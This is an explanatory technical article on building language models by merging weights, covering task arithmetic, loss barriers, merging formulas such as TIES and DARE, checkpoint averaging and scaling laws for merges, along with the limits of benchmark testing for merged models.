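# Building AI Models by Merging, Evolution and Self-Improvement, and Finding the Limits of the Result

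## How new models are made from existing ones

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called *weights*. To set them, a training program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures its error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. Large language models have billions of weights, and few organisations can afford the text and computing power needed to train one from scratch. Many more can start from weights that someone else has published. Several methods now make new models this way, using arithmetic, automatic search or AI agents for much of the work that people used to do in training projects. These methods are often cheap and fast, but they can leave their users with a poor understanding of the models they have made.

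A *base model* is the pretrained network from which several later versions are made. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a narrower set of examples, such as medical questions or polite conversations. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. To fine-tune with less computing power, developers freeze the base model and train a small set of added weights called an *adapter*. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

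The *task vector* comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. It is the list of differences between the fine-tuned weights and the base model's weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

If fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.30 to 0.34, the task vector τ has +0.04 in that position. A builder can multiply τ by a number λ and add the result to the weights θ of any model with the same architecture, giving θ_new = θ + λτ. Adding τ to the base model with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights the opposite way. The plain average of two models fine-tuned from the same base is the base plus half of each task vector.

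### Why averaging two networks can work

Averaging the weights of two good neural networks does not necessarily produce a good one. For example, suppose networks A and B each have inputs x and y and two hidden units, which hold the intermediate values between input and output. In network A, the first unit holds x, the second holds y, and the output is 2 times the first plus 5 times the second, or 2x + 5y. Network B has the same units in the opposite order, with the output weights swapped to match, so it also computes 2x + 5y. If their weights are averaged, each hidden unit holds half of x plus half of y, and both output weights are 3.5. The averaged network therefore computes 3.5x + 3.5y, which differs from 2x + 5y unless x equals y.

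To find out whether a real pair suffers from this, researchers test a series of mixtures on the straight line between the two sets of weights. With L for the error (the "loss"), the *loss barrier* is the highest error on the line minus the average error of its two ends:

barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)), for λ from 0 to 1

When the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are *linearly mode connected*. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, looked for when in training this property appears. They trained an image classifier for a number of steps, made two copies, finished training each copy on its own random ordering of the data, and tested 30 mixtures of the two resulting networks. When the copies were made at the very start of training, the mixtures' error rose to the level of random guessing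 for every network except the smallest. The barrier disappeared when the copies were made at least 3% of the way through training for a small network on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images, and at least 20% of the way through for a larger one on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs.

So models need a shared stretch of training, not just identical starting weights. Versions fine-tuned from one base model share nearly all of their training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network on photographs, quick drawings and chest X-rays, and found no barrier between two copies fine-tuned on the same dataset. Pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers, even when they started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned copies were also closer together. For the drawings, the distance between their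 weights was 219, against 777 for the pair trained from scratch. For the X-rays, the difference was much smaller, 200 against 255.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Song and Zheng (2026), gives two reasons why a common base helps. The first is that pretraining fixes each hidden unit in a particular role and fine-tuning mostly preserves that role, so the mix-up in the toy example does not arise. The second is that parents with a common base tend to be closer together, which limits the error of their average. If the slope of the error surface changes at a rate of at most M, the error of the average exceeds the mean error of the parents by at most (M/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖² is the squared distance between the parents. This bound helps explain why merging nearby models tends to work, but it is of little use for predicting whether a particular merge will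 work, because M for a large network is generally unknown and may be huge. Merging can also fail when the models share a base. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) warn in *Model soups* that fine-tuning with a high learning rate, which means taking large steps, can move a model into a different low-error region from other models fine-tuned from the same base.

Independently trained networks generally need their hidden units matched before their weights are averaged. Reordering the units of a layer, together with the weights that lead in and out of it, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has about 10^55,109 such reorderings. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) search for the reordering that brings one network's weights closest to the other's. Solving this exactly is computationally intractable, so one of their methods finds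 the best order for a single layer while keeping the others fixed, then moves to another layer, and repeats until nothing changes. This usually takes between seconds and a few minutes. With it they produced the first straight path between the weights of two independently trained ResNets with no barrier of higher loss along it. They also constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering connects in this way, and concluded that connectivity results from the usual training methods rather than from the architecture.

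Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) point out in *BUMP* that this first success depended on networks 16 to 32 times wider than normal. In their tests at ordinary width, the barrier stayed large even after alignment. At 16 times the width, mixing in a tenth of an aligned second network raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, while a tenth of an unaligned one lowered it by 0.07. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, took longer. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found the first low-barrier lines between independently trained transformers, including copies of the early language model GPT-2, by allowing other behaviour-preserving transformations besides reordering. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) argues that a straight line between two models' raw weights typically crosses a high barrier,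 but often doesn't once such symmetries are accounted for. In practice, most merging of language models still combines related models rather than independently trained ones.

These results are limited because a barrier is an average over one set of test examples. ImageNet accuracy can stay flat while behaviour changes greatly in ways the test images never elicit. The experiments above also mostly compare networks trained for the same task. Crisostomi (2026) explains in *Model Merging* that when the parents have different specialities, the main difficulty shifts from alignment to interference, where changes that help one task damage another.

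### Four procedures

The simplest procedure is merging by formula. A person picks the parent models, a formula and a few coefficients, and a program computes the new weights. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes MergeKit, an open-source tool that reads these choices from a short text file and can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. Merging by formula changes the weights but not the architecture, and involves no further training. In layer stacking, which hobbyists call "frankenmerging", the builder instead copies whole layers from the parents and stacks them in a new sequence. This changes the order and number of layers but not the weights inside them.

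In merging by search, an algorithm chooses the recipe. It generates candidate merges, scores each on a chosen test, keeps the better ones and varies them to get the next batch. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes a search that can alter how much each parent contributes to each layer, the path that data take through the parents' layers, or both. The parents and the test stay fixed during the search, and no candidate is trained.

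An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on its output, for example by running commands or editing files. A self-modifying agent can edit its own code, including the instructions it sends to the model, the tools it can use, the order in which it works, and the checks it runs before submitting an answer. The model's weights usually stay fixed, so any gain comes from making better use of the same model and may shrink or disappear if someone later switches to a different one.

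Agents can also train a successor. People give them a base model, a computing budget and a target test, which usually stay fixed between attempts. The agents collect or generate training data, write the training code, launch runs, and use the results to change the data and code for the next attempt. The successor's weights change through ordinary training. In a more ambitious arrangement, the successor trains the next model, so the starting model can also change from round to round.

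Builders combine these procedures. Hobbyists often fine-tune a merge, and an agent that trains a successor can include merging among its steps.

### From checkpoint averaging to self-modifying agents

Averaging weights is older than deep learning. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) traces running averages over a training run to Ruppert in 1988 and to Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, who worked on much simpler optimisation problems. Izmailov and colleagues averaged checkpoints from late in a single run, with step sizes large enough to keep the weights moving. The averaged network fit the training data slightly worse than the final checkpoint but did better on new data.

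In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues extended this to separate runs. Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. A *model soup* is an average of several of these models, including some that would otherwise be discarded. Later that year Ilharco and colleagues added up task vectors from models with different specialities.

Hobbyists took the method further than laboratories had. They began with image generators, and for some time, according to Akiba and colleagues, the most popular versions of Stable Diffusion were merges by enthusiasts. MergeKit then made it easy to merge language models too. Hobbyists submitted their merges to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and merged models dominated it by March 2024, according to Akiba and colleagues. Crisostomi says roughly 30% of all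 the models listed were merges, which suggests that merges were more common near the top than in the ranking as a whole. The blog post *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* describes a program that picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them using one of two formulas, also picked at random.

In the discussion thread *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, people who had fine-tuned models complained that others merged their work and overtook them on the leaderboard. Hugging Face staff declined to set up a second ranking but introduced a voluntary "merge" tag, and later hid tagged models from the default view. The staff member clefourrier reported in *Announcement* that some users responded by deleting the tag. By Hugging Face's count, the leaderboard had evaluated over 11,000 models when it closed in March 2025.

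By then, automated search had begun to replace hobbyists' intuition, which Akiba and colleagues likened to a "black art". Agents that rewrite their own source code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), applied a similar cycle of variation and testing to programs.

### What the builder does not know

Goddard and colleagues illustrate their tool by merging Meditron-7B, a medical model, with a general chat model built on the same base, Llama 2. They report six scores for each merged model, three on medical questions and three on general knowledge and reasoning. This is a normal amount of checking for a merge, but users can type anything into the finished model, and six average scores cover a tiny part of how it may respond.

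Some things about a merged model are unknown simply because nobody measured them. None of those six tests measures whether the model still declines dangerous requests, or how it replies to a frightened patient. One participant in the leaderboard thread found that highly ranked merges did worse than their scores implied, particularly at storytelling, which the standard tests did not cover. This is one person's impression, but the gap in the tests is real. More tests could fill it in principle, but choosing them is difficult because builders have no reason to test for a weakness they never suspected.

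Even complete test results for the parents do not determine how their merge will behave. In the toy example, both parents compute 2x + 5y but their average computes 3.5x + 3.5y, which no test of the parents would reveal. Someone with access to the weights can calculate this for a network with two hidden units, but there is no comparable shortcut for billions of weights. Crisostomi lists a predictive theory of mergeability (how much of a model's skill survives merging) among the tasks for future research. The builder has to test the merge itself, because a safety report on a parent can at best suggest how the merge will behave.

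A test result applies only to the version tested, and in this field new versions replace old ones quickly. The same participant in the leaderboard thread complained about contributors who released a first, second and third version within days of each other to gain a fraction of a point, and a staff member wished for a way to count the rounds of fine-tuning or merging between a model and its pretrained ancestor. Self-modifying agents may change through a series of edits with no announced versions. Any of these edits can remove a skill or safeguard that was present at the last inspection, even while the score used to guide the process keeps rising.

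## Merging weights by formula

A merging formula sets one value for each of the merged model's billions of weights, even though each parent model changes a given weight by a different amount. The formulas differ mainly in which of these changes they weaken or drop.

A toy model with three weights is enough to show the differences. Suppose two models fine-tuned from the same base have these task vectors:

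A = (0.4, −0.2, 0.02)

B = (0.3, 0.5, −0.01)

The two agree on the first weight, disagree on the second, and hardly change the third.

### Plain averages and SLERP

Plain averaging adds up the weights of n parents and divides by n:

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

The average of A and B differs from the base model by (0.35, 0.15, 0.005). It includes part of every change, but at the second weight B's increase of 0.5 has shrunk to 0.15, and A's decrease has become an increase. Changes are diluted more as the number of parents grows, so a change that only one of ten models makes shrinks to a tenth of its size. Plain averaging therefore suits versions of one model trained for the same purpose, as in the model soups of Wortsman and colleagues. Song and Zheng distinguish the uniform soup, which includes every version, from the greedy soup, which starts with one model and adds another only if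 the new average does better on a validation set (examples set aside for such decisions).

SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, addresses a geometric side effect of averaging. If two arrows of equal length point in different directions, their average is shorter than either of them. At a right angle it has 71% of their length, and for nearly opposite arrows it almost vanishes. SLERP moves along the arc between the arrows instead of the straight line:

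slerp(t) = [sin((1 − t)ω) / sin ω] v₀ + [sin(tω) / sin ω] v₁

Here v₀ and v₁ are the two models' weights written as long lists, ω is the angle between them, and t runs from 0 (the first model) to 1 (the second). *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) describes SLERP as a way to avoid shrinking the weights, and switches to straight-line interpolation when the two lists are nearly parallel. Two models fine-tuned from one base usually are nearly parallel, because fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly. At an angle of 10 degrees, plain averaging reduces the weights' length as a vector by only 0.4%, so SLERP and plain averaging give almost the same model for such parents. SLERP also doesn't stop conflicting changes from cancelling.

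### Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

Task arithmetic adds the task vectors and scales the sum:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

With two parents and λ = 0.5, this is the plain average, so the advantage over averaging is that the builder can choose λ. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) uses λ = 0.4 when there is no validation data for tuning it. With five parents, that keeps 40% of each parent's change, whereas an average would keep 20%. But the combined step away from the base model gets longer as parents are added, and it may end in a region of weights that no training run has reached.

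A more general version gives each task its own factor λᵢ, so the builder can favour one skill over another. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) also sets out the analogy formula that Ilharco and colleagues tested, τ_new = τ_A + (τ_B − τ_C). Suppose a builder wants a model for French legal texts but has no examples to train on. Using the formula, the builder would take the task vector for English legal texts, add the one for general French and subtract the one for general English.

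Task arithmetic still lets changes from different models interfere with each other. Yadav and colleagues identify two causes. First, many weights change during fine-tuning with little effect on the task, and averaging such a change with another model's important change shrinks the important one. Second, models' changes to the same weight can have opposite signs, as at the second weight in the example. In their tests on eleven fine-tuned models, keeping only the largest 20% of each task vector's entries gave about the same average performance as keeping all of them. Even after this trimming, sign conflicts occurred between pairs of models, and they became more common as more models were merged.

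Their method, TIES, has three steps, which give it its name (trim, elect sign and merge):

1. Trim each task vector by setting all but its largest entries to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the non-zero entries that have this sign, and ignore the others.

The builder then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base model. With the smallest entry trimmed, the example becomes A = (0.4, −0.2, 0) and B = (0.3, 0.5, 0). The entries for the second weight sum to +0.3, so the merge keeps the positive sign and uses only B's entry. The merged task vector is (0.35, 0.5, 0), which preserves B's full change to the second weight and leaves the third weight at its base value.

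The second step chooses each sign by the total size of the changes, not the number of models, so a single change of +0.5 outweighs two changes of −0.2. Trimming also depends only on size, so it removes a small change that matters for safety as readily as an unimportant one. For builders without validation data, Yadav and colleagues' default settings keep the top 20% of entries and set λ to 1.

DARE ("drop and rescale"), described in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, about nine entries in ten become zero and the rest become ten times larger. DARE only modifies the task vectors, so the builder still needs another formula, such as task arithmetic or TIES, to combine them.

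This works because a hidden unit adds up contributions from many inputs. Suppose fine-tuning changed the unit's total by Δh. If the builder drops each weight change with probability p and multiplies the rest by γ, the expected change is (1 − p)γΔh, which equals Δh when γ = 1/(1 − p). But this is an average over possible random draws, and the builder makes only one. The error in a single draw has a variance of p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared contributions to Δh, which is 9 times that sum at p = 0.9 and 99 times at p = 0.99. The method therefore depends on Δh being the sum of many small contributions.

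The experiments fit this explanation. Fine-tuning typically changed weights by less than 0.002, and Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the changes with little loss on tests of instruction-following, maths and code. In a maths model with 70 billion weights, they could drop 99%. Without the rescaling, dropping just 30% or 40% made results noticeably worse. DARE failed on models that had gone through further pretraining, where the changes were around 0.03. Yu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities the base model already has. Their benchmarks cover the skills the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so they don't show whether rarer behaviour survives as well.

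*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that random dropping is sufficient but not necessary. It describes a test that scales positive and negative changes by different factors instead of using a random draw. On its account, the edit only has to be random with respect to the product of each change and the slope of the error at that weight. If an edit systematically favoured one sign of that product, the small effects on the error would add up in one direction instead of cancelling out.

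### Model Stock, Fisher weights and singular vectors

The methods so far leave it to the builder to say how far the merged model should move from the base. Model Stock, from *Model Stock* (2024), calculates this from the angle between the task vectors. The idea is that several models fine-tuned for one purpose are scattered around a common centre, which would make a better model than any of them. Where their task vectors point in similar directions, the shared direction probably reflects the task, and where they diverge, the differences are probably noise. The merged model is a mixture of the parents' average and the base:

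θ_merged = t × θ_average + (1 − t) × θ_base, with t = N cos φ / (1 + (N − 1) cos φ)

Here N is the number of fine-tuned models and φ is the angle between their task vectors. At 60 degrees, t is 0.67 for two models and 0.91 for ten, because averaging more models gives a more reliable estimate of the centre. A and B are almost at right angles (86 degrees), so t is only 0.14 and most of what both models learned is lost in the merge. That is sensible if they are two attempts at the same task, but not if one learned medicine and the other programming.

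Fisher-weighted averaging takes into account how much each weight matters to each parent. For weight j,

θ_merged,j = (F₁ⱼθ₁ⱼ + F₂ⱼθ₂ⱼ + …) / (F₁ⱼ + F₂ⱼ + …)

The importance score Fᵢⱼ measures how much model i's predictions change when weight j changes slightly. To calculate it, a program runs the model on example inputs, finds the slope of the log-probability of its answers with respect to that weight, and averages the squared slopes. If the second weight has a score of 1 in A and 9 in B, the merged change is (1 × −0.2 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.43.

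These scores treat every weight separately. A full Fisher matrix would also record how pairs of weights act together, but for a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Even the simple version needs suitable examples for every task and a lot of memory to compute the slopes. A weight's score also depends on the examples. If they contain no dangerous requests, a weight that matters only for refusing such requests will get a low score.

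The last group of methods works on whole layers. A layer's weights form a matrix, and so do the changes that fine-tuning made to it. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix of changes, D, as a sum of simple components:

D = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each component, v is a pattern in the layer's input, u is the resulting change in its output, and σ is the strength of the link. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1) has only one component, because its second row is half of its first. Crisostomi shows that real task vectors are close to this simple form, with a few components accounting for most of the change in each layer, and traces this to the same property in the gradients that produce them. Crisostomi's TSV-Merge keeps only each parent's strongest components, then makes those from different parents as close to perpendicular as possible, so that an input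 meant for one skill triggers less of another. This second step slightly distorts the components.

Singular vectors need a matrix, so they do not apply to a list of three weights. The table gives the results of the other rules for A and B.

| Rule and setting | Merged task vector | What the rule discards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.35, 0.15, 0.005) | Half of every change; opposite changes partly cancel |
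| SLERP, halfway between the task vectors | (0.48, 0.20, 0.007) | About a third of every change; opposite changes partly cancel |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | (0.28, 0.12, 0.004) | 60% of every change; opposite changes partly cancel |
| TIES, smallest entry trimmed, λ = 1 | (0.35, 0.5, 0) | A's change to the second weight and both changes to the third |
| DARE, p = 0.5, then averaging (one possible draw) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.02) | A random half of the entries: here A's second and B's first and third |
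| Model Stock | (0.049, 0.021, 0.0007) | 86% of the plain average |
| Fisher weights, 1 to 9 at the second weight and otherwise equal | (0.35, 0.43, 0.005) | Nine tenths of A's change to the second weight |

The rules all start from the same two models but give values between 0.02 and 0.5 for the second weight. Yadav and colleagues tested four of these methods, and no merged model matched the separate specialist models it came from.

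### Stacking layers

Layer stacking ("frankenmerging"), which leaves the weights themselves alone, is possible because of the way transformers work. Each layer receives a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and adds its own result to it:

h_next = h + f(h)

Every layer of a model takes in and outputs lists of the same length, so a program can skip, repeat or swap layers and still produce an output. A builder with two 32-layer parents might take layers 1 to 24 of the first and then layers 9 to 32 of the second. The resulting 48-layer model is roughly one and a half times as large as either parent and takes about one and a half times as long to run. Text passes through layers 9 to 24 twice, once in each parent's version.

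Stacking layers from two models disrupts the fit between neighbouring layers where the models join. Layer 9 of the second parent was trained on the output of its own layer 8, but now it receives the output of the first parent's layer 24. Since each layer only adds to the hidden state, the mismatch may be mild when both parents come from the same base. If they come from different bases, a given position in the hidden state can mean different things in each parent, even when the hidden states have the same length. Builders also can't use the loss barrier to detect the mismatch, because no straight line connects models with different numbers of weights. They often train the stacked model further to reduce the mismatch.

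### Averaging checkpoints from one training run

Large developers now also merge checkpoints from a single pretraining run as a matter of routine. They do this to get a better base model out of training they have already paid for, rather than to combine skills.

Pretraining normally ends with *annealing*, when the developer gradually lowers the learning rate so that the weights settle. Before that, large steps keep the weights moving back and forth around a good solution, and averaging several checkpoints cancels some of that movement. An early study, *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024), merged pairs of checkpoints about 200 billion tokens apart (a token is a word or part of a word) and gained around half a point on benchmarks.

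Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance studied the practice at a much larger scale in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) and named it Pre-trained Model Averaging. Most of their models were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Merging checkpoints from the phase with a constant learning rate raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion weights, and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion. They also compared a plain average with two schemes that favour later checkpoints. Favouring later checkpoints helped early in training, but the difference faded, and they settled on a plain average of ten. The best spacing between checkpoints grew with model size, from about 4 billion tokens for their 7-billion-weight model to about 80 billion for the 100-billion-weight one.

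Averaging checkpoints can also replace annealing. Li and colleagues split a run in two at 1.4 trillion tokens, annealed one branch and kept the learning rate constant in the other. The merged checkpoints of the constant branch were clearly better than the annealed branch at first and comparable later. A developer can therefore estimate how good a half-trained model will be without annealing it. In another experiment, they deliberately made a small model's training collapse, averaged three checkpoints from before the collapse, and successfully resumed training from the average. After fine-tuning, however, models that started from a merged checkpoint were only sometimes better than the others.

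Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *WSM* why averaging checkpoints resembles annealing the learning rate. Of four successive checkpoints, the second contains one training update that the first lacks, the third contains two, and the fourth contains three. In their average, the first update has a weight of 3/4 because three of the four checkpoints contain it, the second has a weight of 2/4, and the third 1/4. A steadily falling learning rate would have scaled the same updates in the same way. Weighting the checkpoints differently imitates other schedules. The match is only approximate, because a lower learning rate would also have changed the later updates themselves.

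Tian and colleagues then continued training a model with 16.3 billion weights for 400 billion tokens, once with annealing and once with a constant learning rate followed by merging. Merging gave the higher benchmark average, 63.95 against 62.67, and kept a similar lead after fine-tuning. Both scores are inflated because each comes from the checkpoint that did best on those same benchmarks. The merged model was also slightly worse at plain next-word prediction, so which model is better depends on the test. Combining annealing and merging brought no further gain, whichever came first.

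SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging as a production step. A.X K2 is a Korean mixture-of-experts model with 688 billion weights. The released base model is an average of the last six checkpoints, with later ones counting more. These checkpoints were only about 1.6 billion tokens apart, in a run of roughly 8 trillion. SK Telecom reports that the average was consistently stronger than any of the six checkpoints.

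Merging helped less with Soofi S, a German-English model. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, evaluated 22 merges of late checkpoints, using equal weights, weights that favour later checkpoints, and blends of just two. The best-ranked merge raised German accuracy from 80.10% to 80.34% and lowered English accuracy from 77.39% to 77.28%. They judged this no clear improvement and kept the unmerged checkpoint. Differences this small may be noise. If they are real, merging made the model slightly better in German and slightly worse in English, and a team that tested only in German would have missed the loss.

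Tian and colleagues' findings suggest a reason for the different outcomes. Annealing had already cut Soofi S's learning rate to a hundredth of its peak, so merging had little bounce left to remove. A.X K2's learning rate was still at a tenth of its peak when the last checkpoints were saved. But the two teams also used different data, architectures and tests, so this is a guess.

Nearby checkpoints are safer to average because the small distance between them limits the possible harm, though it also limits the possible gain. By the bound in the previous section, the harm from averaging two models grows at most with the square of the distance d between them. The gain also grows with d² if both models lie in a bowl-shaped region with curvature h along the line between them, where the average beats their mean error by (h/8) × d². Checkpoints from one run are also safer because they learned from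 the same mixture of data with the same goal, so they have no competing skills to overwrite each other.

A merge of two checkpoints can score above their mean and still be worse than the better one. If training is still moving the weights steadily towards a good solution, an average lags behind the latest checkpoint. Li and colleagues saw this early in training, at 204 billion tokens, where merging checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart did worse than not merging. The latest checkpoint is the obvious comparison for such merges, since it is available and should be about equally good at everything, but someone who merges a medical model with a programming model has no single model to compare the result with.

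### What the builder has to choose

The choice of method depends mostly on how the parents are related. Plain averaging and Model Stock suit parents trained for the same task, while task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and the singular-vector methods are designed to combine different skills. Fisher weights can serve either purpose if the builder has suitable examples and enough memory.

Builders must next choose the scaling factor λ and the share of each task vector to keep. If λ is too low, the merged model learns little from its parents, and if it is too high, merging may damage the base model's abilities. Settings that suit one model may work poorly for another. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% or more of the changes, but in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) DARE worked better on Google's Gemma-2-9b with a drop rate of 30%. Builders therefore try several values, by hand or with an automatic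 search, and any test they use to choose among them can no longer serve as a held-out test of the finished model.

Developers can also train the merged model a little more. The technical report *Command A* (2025), on a language model for businesses, calls merging "a coarse operation" that may not produce even a locally optimal set of weights. A few fine-tuning steps at a low learning rate improved the merged model considerably, and it then equalled or surpassed the specialist models it was made from on many measures. However, this training produces another model to test.

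Finally, the builder chooses a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. That number picks out a row of weights in the model's embedding table. Parents from the same base share most of their vocabulary, but fine-tuners often add tokens of their own, such as one that marts the end of the user's turn. Row 32,001 may then stand for the end of a turn in one parent and the start of a tool's output in the other, and a formula that averages the tables row by row will blend the two. The builder can keep the base model's vocabulary, adopt one parent's, or combine them and match rows by token instead of by number. If a token is in only one parent's vocabulary, the builder usually copies that parent's row. The rest of the merged network is only partly trained to use that row, and the resulting errors can be hard to spot. A model that handles the end-of-turn token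 badly may answer benchmark questions correctly but, in a real conversation, go on to write the user's next message.

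## Choosing which models to merge and predicting the result

After choosing a formula, a builder still has to decide which models to merge. Popular base models have many fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face, and a builder can rarely tell from their descriptions whether two of them will merge well. Researchers have tried to predict this from the number of models, their tasks and measurements of the parent models, but they disagree about what matters most.

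### What a merge of ordinary public models yields

Many merging experiments use specialist models that researchers trained for the experiment, each on a clearly separate task. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) instead used models that other people had published for their own purposes. They collected twelve fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion weights. The versions of Llama 3.2 3B included a maths model, a smart-home assistant and a model for evaluating offers on the television show *Shark Tank*.

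For each base model, they merged random sets of two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tuned versions, with 15 sets of each size, and then all twelve. They scored the results on sixteen benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The fine-tuned versions scored on average 1.1 percentage points lower than their base models, and only a quarter of them beat their base model. The table shows how the merges compared with the base model, in percentage points averaged over the four base models.

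| Method | 2 models | 4 models | 8 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +0.43 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

Iso-C makes the singular components of the combined change equally strong, while Subspace Boosting strengthens the weaker ones. Only task arithmetic improved reliably on the base model, beating it in every merge of six or more models, though generally by less than one point. Subspace Boosting did badly in small merges, and Hitit and colleagues attribute its gains in large ones to the task arithmetic it builds on.

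Their version of task arithmetic was in effect a plain average, because MergeKit divides the sum of the task vectors by their number by default. The task vectors were nearly perpendicular, and the average of twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 29% as long as each of them. The merged models therefore stayed close to the base model, and changing λ between 0.1 and 1.9 made little difference. When Hitit and colleagues added the vectors without dividing, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose. TSV-Merge and Iso-C also moved the models much further from the base. Averaging probably produced its small gain more by cancelling out the damage that individual fine-tuning runs did to general ability than by combining the models' special skills.

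Hitit and colleagues also report that averaging usually beat the best of the twelve fine-tuned versions, but their figures don't support this. In the same table, nine of the twelve versions of Qwen3 4B scored above the supposed best one, which is impossible. The figures for the other three base models contain similar contradictions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the merge of all twelve scored 0.6 points below the reference version. A builder who wants one strong general model may therefore do better to test the existing versions and pick one.

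Combining maths and medical models in one merge did not seem to hurt performance on either subject. Hitit and colleagues merged three maths models and three medical models, and the merge of all six did about as well on each subject as a merge of that subject's three models. This compares merges only with other merges, so it does not show how much of the original specialists' skill the merges kept. Each set of twelve models also contained at least one "abliterated" model, whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been deliberately removed, and none of the sixteen benchmarks tests for refusals.

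### How much each added model brings

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked for a formula that predicts the benefit of merging more models. They took Qwen2.5 models in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights, and trained nine specialists ("experts") for each size: five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in programming. They then merged sets of one to nine experts by averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, which gave 10,866 models in total.

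They measured cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. With nine experts, the loss was 0.739 for the smallest base model and 0.430 for the one with 32 billion weights, which correspond to typical probabilities of 48% and 65% for the right token. The fitted formula for the expected loss is:

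L(N, k) = L* + B / N^β + A₀ / (N^γ × (k + b))

Here N is the number of weights in the base model, k is the number of experts, and the other symbols are constants that Wang and colleagues fitted to the measurements. The first two terms form a floor, the loss that would remain with any number of experts. The floor is lower for larger base models. Adding experts reduces only the last term. The formula accounts for more than 98% of the variation in the averaged measurements.

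Going from k to k + 1 experts lowers the expected loss by A / ((k + b)(k + 1 + b)), where A = A₀/N^γ. With b = 0, the second expert removes A/2, the third A/6, the fourth A/12 and the ninth only A/72. In the experiments, five experts typically gave 85% of the improvement available from nine, and six gave 90%.

The 1/k pattern follows from averaging. Each expert's task vector can be split into a part that all experts share on average, μ, and a deviation of its own. Averaging k experts leaves μ unchanged but divides the variance of the deviations by k. If the loss near the base model is roughly a quadratic function of the weights, then:

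expected loss ≈ loss at (θ_base + μ) + Tr(HΣ) / 2k

H describes how sharply the loss curves around the base model and Σ how widely the experts' task vectors are spread. Tr(HΣ) multiplies the spread in each direction by the curvature there and adds up the results. The floor therefore depends on what the experts have in common, and the removable part depends on how much they differ. The same reasoning predicts that results vary less between random sets of k experts as k grows, which Wang and colleagues observed. For models with 32 billion weights, the four merging methods were within about 2% of one another by the time eight experts were merged.

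Hitit and colleagues' results for averaging follow a similar curve, although they come from benchmarks and unrelated public models. If we assume that merging k models gains a − c/k points, and fit a and c to their results for one and two models, the formula predicts gains of about 0.5 points for four models and 0.9 for twelve. The measured gains were 0.50 and 1.02 points.

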